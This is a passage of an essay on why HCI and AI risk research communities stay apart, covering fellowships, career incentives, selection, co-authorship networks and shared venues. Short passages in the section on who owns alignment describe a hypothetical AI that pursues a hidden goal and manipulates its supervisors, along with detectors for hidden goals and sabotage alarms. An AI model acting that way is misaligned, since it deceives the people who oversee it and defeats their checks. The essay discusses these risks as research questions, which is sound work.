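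Companies run fellowships too. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and does not require a doctorate, machine learning experience or published papers. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship in April.

| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks, usually extended | 4 months | Almost 5 months |
| Pay | $19,200, plus housing and meals | $3,850 a week | Monthly stipend |
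| Expected output | Research project and poster | Public output, such as a paper | Paper, benchmark or dataset |
| Results so far | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in the field | Over 65% published; over 35% joined Anthropic | First cohort finishes in February 2027 |

MATS reports more than 215 publications in four years. In its 2025 survey of 106 alumni, about 64% had published something since the programme, and about a third had a paper at a leading conference. Both figures are probably too high for alumni in general, because successful people are more likely to answer the survey. An earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, found that the most common type of publication was a LessWrong post, which 45% had written.

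John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 for *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*. The interviewees trusted direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague they knew, more than credentials, interviews or publications. They gave ordinary academic references little weight because, as one put it, every professor calls their students brilliant. Organisations had too few senior people to supervise beginners and could not risk a bad hire. A fellowship helps because it gives a mentor with a known reputation three months or more to watch someone work.

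The fellowship can serve the same purpose for government institutes, since the UK's AI Security Institute supervised some MATS fellows in summer 2026. Teichman's interviewees also wanted candidates for policy jobs to have direct experience of government, which technically strong candidates often lacked.

### What crossing costs

An assistant professor of HCI whose department will send her work to outside reviewers in summer 2028 might spend summer 2027 writing forum posts on how people supervise AI agents, and so miss CHI's September deadline. If CHI keeps its present calendar, she could next submit in September 2028 and would get a decision that December, months after the reviewers received her file, so the file would be one paper short. The posts might have had thousands of readers, but the reviewers have no agreed way of counting the posts toward promotion.

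A doctoral student may have to apply for faculty jobs before she knows whether CHI has accepted her paper, because CHI's decisions arrive in mid-December, around the time when many applications are due. She might also worry that working on AI safety will hurt her reputation. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told the publication Transformer that academics used to view alignment with the kind of suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Saphra also called safety research a "super, super hot topic" among students now, so the risk to a student's reputation is probably falling.

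Most of the loss comes from writing posts instead of a paper, since summarising a finished paper for the forum takes only about a day. A summary may also get the professor noticed by someone who could later provide a reference for a job in AI safety, though that helps only if she or one of her students wants such a job.

An AI risk fellow who spends a year on a user study may run out of funding before a conference decides on the paper. For example, a fellow who starts at MATS in June 2027 and gets the longest extension could spend much of the first 12 weeks getting ethics approval and recruiting participants. If he finishes in May 2028, he can post a preprint immediately, but CHI would not decide on the paper until December, about four months after his funding ends.

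The delay at CHI would do him little harm with AI safety employers, who do not insist on archival papers. Having fewer people able to vouch for him would hurt him more. At the pace of Anthropic's programme, a fellow who experiments on models could finish three projects in that year, perhaps with three mentors, while he would have one project and one mentor. That mentor might be unable to judge the quality of a user study and would have seen little of his machine learning code. Teichman found that technical employers mostly want people who can run experiments quickly on an established research agenda, and a year-long study gives them little evidence of that ability.

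He could reduce the penalty by running a shorter experiment or taking on an HCI professor as a second supervisor. The penalty may also shrink, as Teichman's interviewees expected AI to take over much junior technical work within two to five years, and judgement and "human-facing capabilities" to become more valuable. If he wants to go on to a doctorate in HCI, the user study will help him more than three sets of model experiments.

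### Who has crossed, and how

Shen and Tamkin's experiment on programmers is the clearest documented case of a user study that came out of an AI risk fellowship. Shen had a stipend from Anthropic and a mentor, Tamkin, who wanted to study people. The mentor seems to have mattered more than the programme's agenda. Anthropic's advertisement for its May and July 2026 cohorts listed Tamkin as a mentor, but all five research areas it named, including interpretability and scalable oversight, were about models.

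Shen and Tamkin released the study as a preprint, and it still reached people interested in HCI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), on feedback that discourages people from handing their thinking over to an assistant, cites both the study and a report from a CHI workshop on AI and human thought. So research can cross into HCI without an archival paper, at least when the result bears on a question HCI researchers are already asking.

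Lennart Wachowiak came from the other direction. ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England, lists him in *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* as a technical AI safety fellow whose research covers explainability, human–AI interaction and robotics. He was finishing a doctorate at a training centre for safe and trusted AI run by King's College London and Imperial College London, and had interned at Google DeepMind. Because the centre is defined by a problem instead of a discipline, he avoided some of the choice that the assistant professor faces.

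The people in these two cases combined the subjects and methods of both communities, but the cases do not show that they published in both sets of venues over a long period. Nobody appears to have counted the researchers who have. Counting the mixed authors in Roytburg and Miller's network would not answer the question, because those authors connect AI safety with AI ethics rather than with HCI.

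Neither MATS nor Anthropic opened a track for research on people in 2025 or 2026. The two tracks MATS added in autumn 2026 were for biosecurity and for founding organisations and building the field, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. None of MATS's seven current tracks is about how people use AI.

Anthropic came closer in May, when it advertised a workstream called "Economics & Societal Impacts" and listed Shen and Tamkin's study among its past projects (Anthropic, 2026). But the research areas it described were mostly labour markets, security and policy, and by September it had dropped "Societal Impacts" from the workstream's name (USC Viterbi, *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program*, 2026). Applicants still needed strong Python skills, which would exclude many HCI researchers who do interviews and fieldwork.

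OpenAI's pilot fellowship is the most open to HCI researchers by its stated criteria. OpenAI lists HCI and social science among the backgrounds it wants and the oversight of AI agents among its priorities. Fellows have almost five months, which is enough for a short experiment but probably not for fieldwork. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also runs the *AI and Society Fellowship* for academics in economics, law, international relations or an adjacent discipline, so an HCI researcher would have to argue that her field was close enough.

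### Training or selection

The two career paths produce researchers with different habits, but the people who enter them may have differed from the start. Someone who expects AI to escape human control within five years has little reason to begin a six-year doctorate. People who became interested in computers by watching others struggle with them may find most alignment research irrelevant to that interest.

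MATS also selects partly on belief. For summer 2026, applicants ranked the risks from AI, and MATS scored each ranking by how closely it matched a reference order. According to MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors shortlisted 15.1% of the best-matching fifth of applicants and 3.8% of the worst-matching fifth. About 59% of the shortlist came from the two best-matching fifths and 21% from the two worst. Even if the fellowship changed nobody's mind, its fellows would agree with one another more than its applicants did. The number of AI safety activities applicants had taken part in hardly predicted success.

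Applications are a poor guide to who will do well. MATS (2026) found that scores on a commercial coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them, perhaps partly because people admitted despite low scores had other strengths. Across three cohorts, the whole application accounted for 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings. Much of what makes a good fellow must come from the project, the mentor, the training or qualities that an application doesn't capture.

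In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Improved skills are a result of training, but a stronger CV and a reference partly certify ability that the fellow already had, which still saves employers time.

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. She notes that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have joined without a stipend. Such motivated people might have entered the field anyway, in which case a high employment rate would reflect MATS's selection of participants more than its training.

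She proposes a regression discontinuity design, in which researchers would compare applicants who scored just above the admission cutoff with those who scored just below it. Because the two groups were almost equally good when they applied, a large gap in their later careers would probably be due to the programme. Much of the outcome data is public, such as where people work and what they have published.

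This design would not work well with the main score MATS used in summer 2026 to decide which applicants reached the mentors. Mentors almost never shortlisted applicants just above the cutoff, so almost no one near it on either side received the training. Comparing the 126 people who received offers with the 63 whom mentors shortlisted but put on the waiting list would be more informative. If 75% of those with offers ended up in the field, a study of that size could usually detect a difference of 20 percentage points but would probably miss one of 10. Pooling several cohorts would make smaller differences easier to detect.

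Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster, whether or not they would have entered it eventually. He opposed another reader's suggestion to admit some applicants at random, because mentors are volunteers who want to choose whom they work with and he thinks human-level AI is only a few years away. Neither objection applies to a study of past applicants. A more serious problem for such a study is that a few exceptional fellows may account for most of a programme's value, and comparing applicants near the admission cutoff would miss them. Thomas-Walters answers that exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without help.

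Employment is the wrong outcome for explaining the distance from HCI, however, because a fellow could get a job because of MATS and still have arrived with fixed ideas about which research matters. MATS could ask fellows and waitlisted applicants to rank the risks again a year later. It could also ask both groups how useful they think user studies are, once when they apply and again afterwards. If the fellows' answers changed more than the waitlisted applicants' did, training would be the likely cause. HCI departments could put the same questions to the doctoral students they admit and to applicants who narrowly miss a place. They would need to wait several years for the answers, because students' views can change throughout a doctorate, which lasts much longer than a 12-week fellowship.

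## Whether institutions caused the distance and whether shared ones reduce it

HCI and AI risk researchers publish, raise money and find jobs in different ways, and these differences could be what keeps them apart. The argument rests on three premises:

- each community rewards its own kind of output;
- producing the other community's kind is costly and earns little;
- researchers respond to rewards.

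If all three hold, the communities will stay apart even where their aims agree.

### Testing the premises

The two fields reward researchers differently, but comparing a CHI paper with a forum post exaggerates the difference. A NeurIPS paper helps a professor in most computing departments get tenure, and AI risk researchers read NeurIPS papers too, so an HCI researcher can sometimes earn credit in both communities with one paper.

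Publishing in the other field's venues takes more work for AI risk researchers than for HCI researchers. Summarising a finished paper for LessWrong is quick, while a user study could take an AI risk fellow a year. If the work involved were the main obstacle, HCI researchers should post on the forums far more often than AI risk researchers take part in CHI, but nobody appears to have counted. If few HCI researchers post on the forums, something else must be stopping them, such as low rewards, distrust or lack of interest.

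Some employers also hinder researchers who want to study people, because they have no formal ethics review. Interviewees in nonprofits and industry told Bo and colleagues that this made it hard to work with human subjects. A manager at one nonprofit instead pays for student fellowships at universities, which can provide ethical oversight.

The premise that researchers respond to rewards has the least support, because Bo and colleagues' respondents rated career and publication worries as minor barriers. They rated time and money as bigger barriers, which are partly institutional, but these ratings did not differ significantly between disciplines. One technical interviewee thought HCI work would appeal more to AI safety researchers if it were presented with different terms and motivations. If that is right, researchers' tastes matter as well as rewards, because presenting a study differently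 does not reduce its cost.

Some evidence suggests that researchers stay apart even when they agree. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model label the themes of the 163 papers they had not classed as disengaged. About three-quarters of these papers in each field shared the theme that safety claims need better evidence. The most common topic within that theme, safety tests and benchmarks, appeared in 67% of the coexistence papers, which do not discuss the other field's arguments, compared with 49% of the bridging papers. However, these papers are a small minority, and they show agreement between AI safety and AI ethics, which may not extend to HCI.

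### Rival explanations

At least four other explanations fit the same separation. They differ in what they predict.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Institutions | Researchers cross over when a venue, funder or hiring rule changes, even if their beliefs stay the same |
| Prior disagreement about risks | Researchers who agree about the risks work together, whoever funds or publishes them |
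| Selection of like-minded people | Newcomers already differ when they enter, and later changes in rewards have little effect |
| Mutual distrust | Reviewers rate the same paper lower when they learn that it comes from the other community |
| Ordinary specialisation | The gap is no wider than between neighbouring fields that have never quarrelled |

Roytburg and Miller describe two disagreements between AI safety and AI ethics. Ethics researchers complain that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from people whom AI already harms, many of them in marginalised groups. Engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model. Both complaints are about priorities and methods, so two researchers could agree that the same risks are real and still think the other is wasting scarce money.

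Published papers seem to rarely reject a risk or remedy outright. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's model applied its labels 1,254 times and recorded the paper's stance each time. The paper endorsed the risk or remedy in 71% of cases, endorsed it with conditions in 26%, and contested it in 1.4%. These figures probably understate the conflict. One label was "Critical examination of AI concepts and narratives", so a paper attacking fears of superintelligence could be counted as an endorsement. The 163 papers would also leave out researchers who disagree too strongly to discuss the other field at all.

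The subjects on which the fields meet also suggest that disagreement does not fully explain the distance between them. Learning from human preferences is contentious because critics doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target. Yet it appears in 25% of bridging papers and 38% of confrontational ones, compared with 10% of disengaged ones. Hardly anyone objects to making models robust to attack, but none of the bridging or confrontational papers deals with it. Disagreement seems to bring the fields into contact as well as drive them apart, while the lack of contact on technical subjects looks more like ordinary specialisation. Someone would have to apply the same measures to two fields with no history of conflict, such as HCI and database research, to find out how much of the gap is ordinary.

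Distrust exists on both sides. A technical interviewee told Bo and colleagues that AI safety researchers probably have some prejudice against traditional academia, because they think much of the good research has come from elsewhere. Researchers could measure this prejudice cheaply by sending reviewers identical abstracts with different affiliations, but nobody appears to have done so.

Selection by belief is harder to separate from the influence of institutions. MATS scored applicants partly on how they ranked the risks from AI, but that scoring rule is an institutional choice that MATS could change. People who disagree can also found institutions that then recruit others who share their views.

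### Separation at the same conferences

Shared conferences are evidently not enough to bring safety and ethics researchers together. Roytburg and Miller found strong separation between the two groups in a sample where more than half the papers on each side came from conferences other than FAccT and AIES. Many authors from both groups therefore publish at the same machine learning and language-processing conferences, but most still write with people on their own side.

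Venues may still matter. Roytburg and Miller calculated homophily for all twelve conferences together, so authors who publish only at FAccT add to the measured separation. A better test would analyze the released data one conference at a time. If authors at NeurIPS alone were as divided as the whole network, separate venues could hardly be the main cause.

Large conferences also provide little contact. The original sample included 15,407 NeurIPS papers, and two people can present at a conference that size for years without meeting. Researchers usually find co-authors in their own laboratory or department, or through a supervisor, long before they submit anything. Hiring and supervision may therefore affect co-authorship more than venues do.

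Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the fields overlap in subject but not in authors. But earlier in the paper, they suggest that disagreements over risk, evidence and moral priority underlie the separation. They also blame separate funding and academic departments, neither of which they measured. Their network shows that the division exists, but it is compatible with every explanation in the table.

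### The dispute over who owns alignment

Some HCI researchers think that alignment is their own subject under a new name. Gilbert (2024) argues in *HCC Is All You Need* that it is a type of human-centered computing (HCC), which he defines as including HCI. He limits the claim to what he calls the sensible kind of alignment, which tries to make AI systems respect people's intentions and values. He writes that HCC researchers have asked for over 40 years whose wants a technology should serve, how to find out what those people want, how stable their wants are and whether they can help design it. He wants alignment researchers to use this work "instead of re-inventing" it, and suggests that the word "alignment" may be unnecessary.

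Gilbert also puts the argument as an equation, as a joke about the conventions of AI papers:

{(AI, L) : L ∈ 𝓛, AI ∈ arg min ∫ L(AI′, h) dh} ⊂ HCC

The loss function L measures how badly a system AI′ serves a human want h, and 𝓛 is the family of such functions. The integral adds up the loss over everything people want, and "arg min" selects the systems with the lowest total. According to the equation, every pairing of such a system with its loss function belongs to human-centered computing.

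Gilbert uses the equation to claim ownership but does not argue for that claim. He cites HCC research on each of his questions but gives no example of alignment researchers rediscovering a particular finding. He also writes that the term rose to prominence among "AGI and crypto researchers/enthusiasts/grifters", which is unlikely to persuade many AI risk researchers to read the literature he recommends.

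Which field owns a topic affects which earlier work authors must cite, who reviews their work and which programme funds it. In a May 2024 post on a statistics blog, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman recalls that many HCI researchers bristled when the machine learning researcher Michael Jordan called for a new "human-centric engineering discipline". In her account, this dispute over territory led some of the better-resourced ones to found centres for human-centred AI or take leading positions at technology companies, so that nobody could overlook them.

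Hullman thinks HCI can help alignment considerably, but not in the way machine learning researchers expect. For example, they might want people to choose the better of two model answers. HCI researchers could help design the task, but psychophysics and decision science may have more relevant findings, and machine learning researchers could probably work out the rest themselves. HCI's main contribution would be to question whether comparing answers is the right way to learn what different groups of people need. Hullman compares this to hiring a statistician to fix an analysis and being told that the data are wrong for the question.

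She sees little incentive for the average machine learning researcher to accept such help, because the collaboration would be slow and messy in a field that moves fast. This supports the institutional argument, but it also suggests another obstacle, since a researcher who wants a better rating task may not welcome advice to start again, even with a generous grant.

Hullman argues that HCI researchers who want to change another field must first learn it well enough to make concrete suggestions, which may mean becoming machine learning researchers for a time and publishing at machine learning conferences. When a commenter asked for cases in which an HCI approach had forced a team to redo a project, Hullman mentioned a tool for global health experts working on disease outbreaks. Its designers first thought of displaying numerical uncertainty, then realised that the bigger problem was the varying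 quality of data from different places, which only the experts knew about. She added that such cases are hard to find because teams that study users early tend to avoid the worst mistakes. HCI's successes may therefore be hard to show to outsiders.

AI risk researchers have a good answer to Gilbert, though the fullest version comes from another, unnamed commenter on Hullman's post. The commenter imagines a powerful system that nobody fully understands, part of which has come to pursue a goal that conflicts with human goals. The system is clever enough to manipulate people to achieve that goal. A better user interface would not obviously help, because the fault lies inside the system.

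Gilbert's equation starts from systems that already minimise the loss, so it leaves out AI risk researchers' fear that training will produce a system that scores well and then pursues a different goal. Shen and colleagues describe the usual distinction between outer alignment, which means specifying the right goal, and inner alignment, which means getting the system to adopt it reliably. HCC researchers have a strong claim to much of outer alignment but a weak one to inner alignment, where the main questions concern what training does to a neural network.

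Hullman replied that HCI covers far more than the interface and that its researchers want people's needs considered at every stage of design. This correction is fair, and it applies to the commenter's own example, because whether a system can manipulate its supervisors depends partly on the supervisors. AI risk researchers could build a detector for hidden goals, and HCI researchers could test whether a tired employee with a deadline would act on its warning. The commenter welcomed such contributions. The problem needs work from both fields, and arguing over the name does not settle how to divide it.

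### IASEAI as a shared venue

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the most direct attempt to bring safety and ethics researchers together. The nonprofit was founded in 2024 and is based in Paris, and Stuart Russell is its president, according to Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*. It held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in February 2025. Attendance was free but by invitation, and applicants submitted a statement of interest or an abstract, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*.

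The first programme prominently featured people known for warning about extreme risks. Geoffrey Hinton gave a keynote, and Yoshua Bengio and Russell also attended, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*. The conference ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and industry, as the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reports. The second conference, at UNESCO's headquarters in 2026, focused on global governance and safety standards, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference*. People can support the same international rules without agreeing on how to do research, so a policy agenda may unite the two groups more easily than a scientific one.

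The papers from the second conference are more varied than the first conference's list of speakers. The *Proceedings of IASEAI Conference*, published in July 2026, contain 58 items, ordered alphabetically by first author. The 25 from Li to Scher include papers on whether advanced models can act stealthily, an international agreement to prevent premature superintelligence, fairness in recommendation systems and AI companies' environmental policies. Some are close to HCI, such as one on opacity in AI-mediated mental health support and another on which tasks people want robots to do. But a volume can mix subjects even if its contributors never talk to each other. Roytburg and Miller note that IASEAI's call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

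Two of Bo and colleagues' interviewees were disappointed with the conference. A governance researcher with at least ten years' experience said "the safety groups have money and presence", and a sociotechnical researcher said the attempt at bridging "didn't quite work this year". Interviewees appreciated venues of this kind but felt the community still reflected AI safety more than AI ethics. These are only the impressions of a few volunteers.

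IASEAI's funding is consistent with the remark about money. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for its work on catastrophic risks, announced a recommended grant of $1.85 million to IASEAI in *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) and a further $1.95 million in a second announcement (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Both grants are for general support, and neither announcement mentions conditions on the programme. IASEAI also gives other groups a say. For example, the head of CDAC Network, a civil society organisation, sits on the council that develops IASEAI's policies.

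Publication at IASEAI should count for something in an academic career because the proceedings are archival. AAAI Press processes accepted papers, takes a copyright agreement from the authors and registers a permanent identifier for each one. Archival status gives IASEAI an advantage over workshops, but it also prevents HCI researchers from publishing the same paper again at CHI. An assistant professor with one good user study would probably still choose CHI, because the people who assess her for tenure know it.

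Two IASEAI conferences are too few to show whether a shared venue changes behaviour, and people who attend a conference on safe and ethical AI already differ from those who stay away. If the organisers kept a list of the applicants they turned down under the invitation system, researchers could compare them with similar people who attended and see which group later cited or wrote with researchers in the other field more often. If the attendees did, that would be good evidence that the venue changed their behaviour. If there were no difference, IASEAI might still be a useful meeting place for people who already worked across the two fields.

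### Whether the gap should close

Closer contact could spare researchers from solving the same problem twice. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI safety and AI ethics both work on interpretability, unreliable benchmarks and human values, and they warn that separate groups can rediscover each other's ideas without citing them. Nobody has measured how much duplication there is. Some duplication may be useful, because a second team that independently reaches the same result has in effect checked the first team's work.

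Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh make a stronger case with problems that neither side can solve alone. They cite research showing that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a language model against marginalised groups, and a proof that learning both privately and robustly is harder than doing either alone. A team that tests only its own safeguard would miss such conflicts. The same applies to HCI, since an alarm that detects nearly every act of sabotage may fail in practice if it also produces so many false warnings that supervisors ignore it.

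The case for keeping some distance is that independent groups make different mistakes. Suppose one team tests an oversight tool on models and another tests it with people. If each misses a serious flaw 30% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will miss it only 9% of the time. If they merge and settle on one method, the chance of missing it returns to 30%. But the benefit disappears if nobody reads both results, so this argument gives little support to the two fields ignoring each other's work.

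Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that a forced synthesis would weaken both lines of research, and think the two communities' different priorities and funding sources might make a merger impractical. They see some use in avoiding the other field, because researchers can get on with technical work and protect their funding from political fights. They also see some use in open confrontation, because it can expose whose evidence a field treats as authoritative.

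If the fields merged as unequal partners, they would also have to settle whose standards prevail. If AI safety groups bring most of the money, HCI researchers might give up the fieldwork that makes their contribution distinctive in order to get grants. One of Bo and colleagues' sociotechnical interviewees wanted fields to acknowledge each other's perspectives without flattening their differences. In practice, that would mean working together on problems that need both kinds of evidence and separately on the rest.

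### Proposals for joining the communities

Roytburg and Miller want mixed panels to review work that crosses the divide. A panel with both kinds of expertise could notice an unoriginal user study as well as a badly trained model. But it could also reject more papers if every author had to meet two sets of standards. Asking each reviewer to judge only the parts they understand would reduce that risk, but someone would still have to weigh their assessments.

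The AI ethics conference AIES already draws its programme chairs each year from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and ethics and philosophy, according to the *Proceedings of the Ninth AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (AAAI Press, 2026). Even so, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed nearly all AIES and FAccT papers as disengaged from AI safety. A panel can include many disciplines but nobody from the community it is meant to reach, so organisers would have to recruit AI risk and HCI researchers specifically.

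Joint tracks would give crossover papers a recognised place at a conference. The AI conference AAAI had a special track on alignment in 2025 and asked reviewers whether each paper's evaluation was good enough to show that its methods served alignment. A track on one subject helps its authors find suitable reviewers, but everyone else can ignore it. Roytburg and Miller propose tracks, workshops and doctoral meetings that require technical and social scientists to write together. Such a rule would lower homophily even if the co-authors learned nothing from each other, so a better sign of success would be a second joint paper that no rule required. The rule could also encourage token partners, much as Bo and colleagues fear that requiring human participants would lead to human-washing.

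Co-supervision deals more directly with unfamiliar methods, which technical researchers rated as a bigger barrier than sociotechnical researchers did. Bo and colleagues recommend it along with research visits, funded rotations and tracks for human research in AI safety fellowships. An HCI professor could help a student recruit participants and get ethics approval, while an AI risk mentor made sure the experiment tested a realistic failure. The student would also have two people to write references, one for each job market. However, the supervisors may want different theses, so they would need to agree early on what the thesis must include. Co-supervision looks the most promising of all the proposals for HCI and AI risk research because it can start with two willing supervisors and does not need a new conference.

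Bo and colleagues also want funders to allow for the higher cost of studying people. One of their interviewees said fieldwork might take ten times as long as other studies and still be smaller, because researchers depend on partners such as hospitals. A grant could pay for participants, a research assistant and some of the professor's teaching time. Calls for proposals that list technical topics also discourage HCI researchers from applying. Bo and colleagues cite the Alignment Project as a fund aimed mainly at technical work, although its agenda includes cognitive science.

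More money would probably increase human research without closing the gap between disciplines. Sociotechnical researchers are short of funds too, and they know how to write a convincing proposal for a user study, so they would win many of the new grants. Funders who want to bring the communities together could reserve some grants for teams with a member from each. They could then choose at random among proposals that reviewers rated equally, and compare how many winners and losers later published in the other community's venues.
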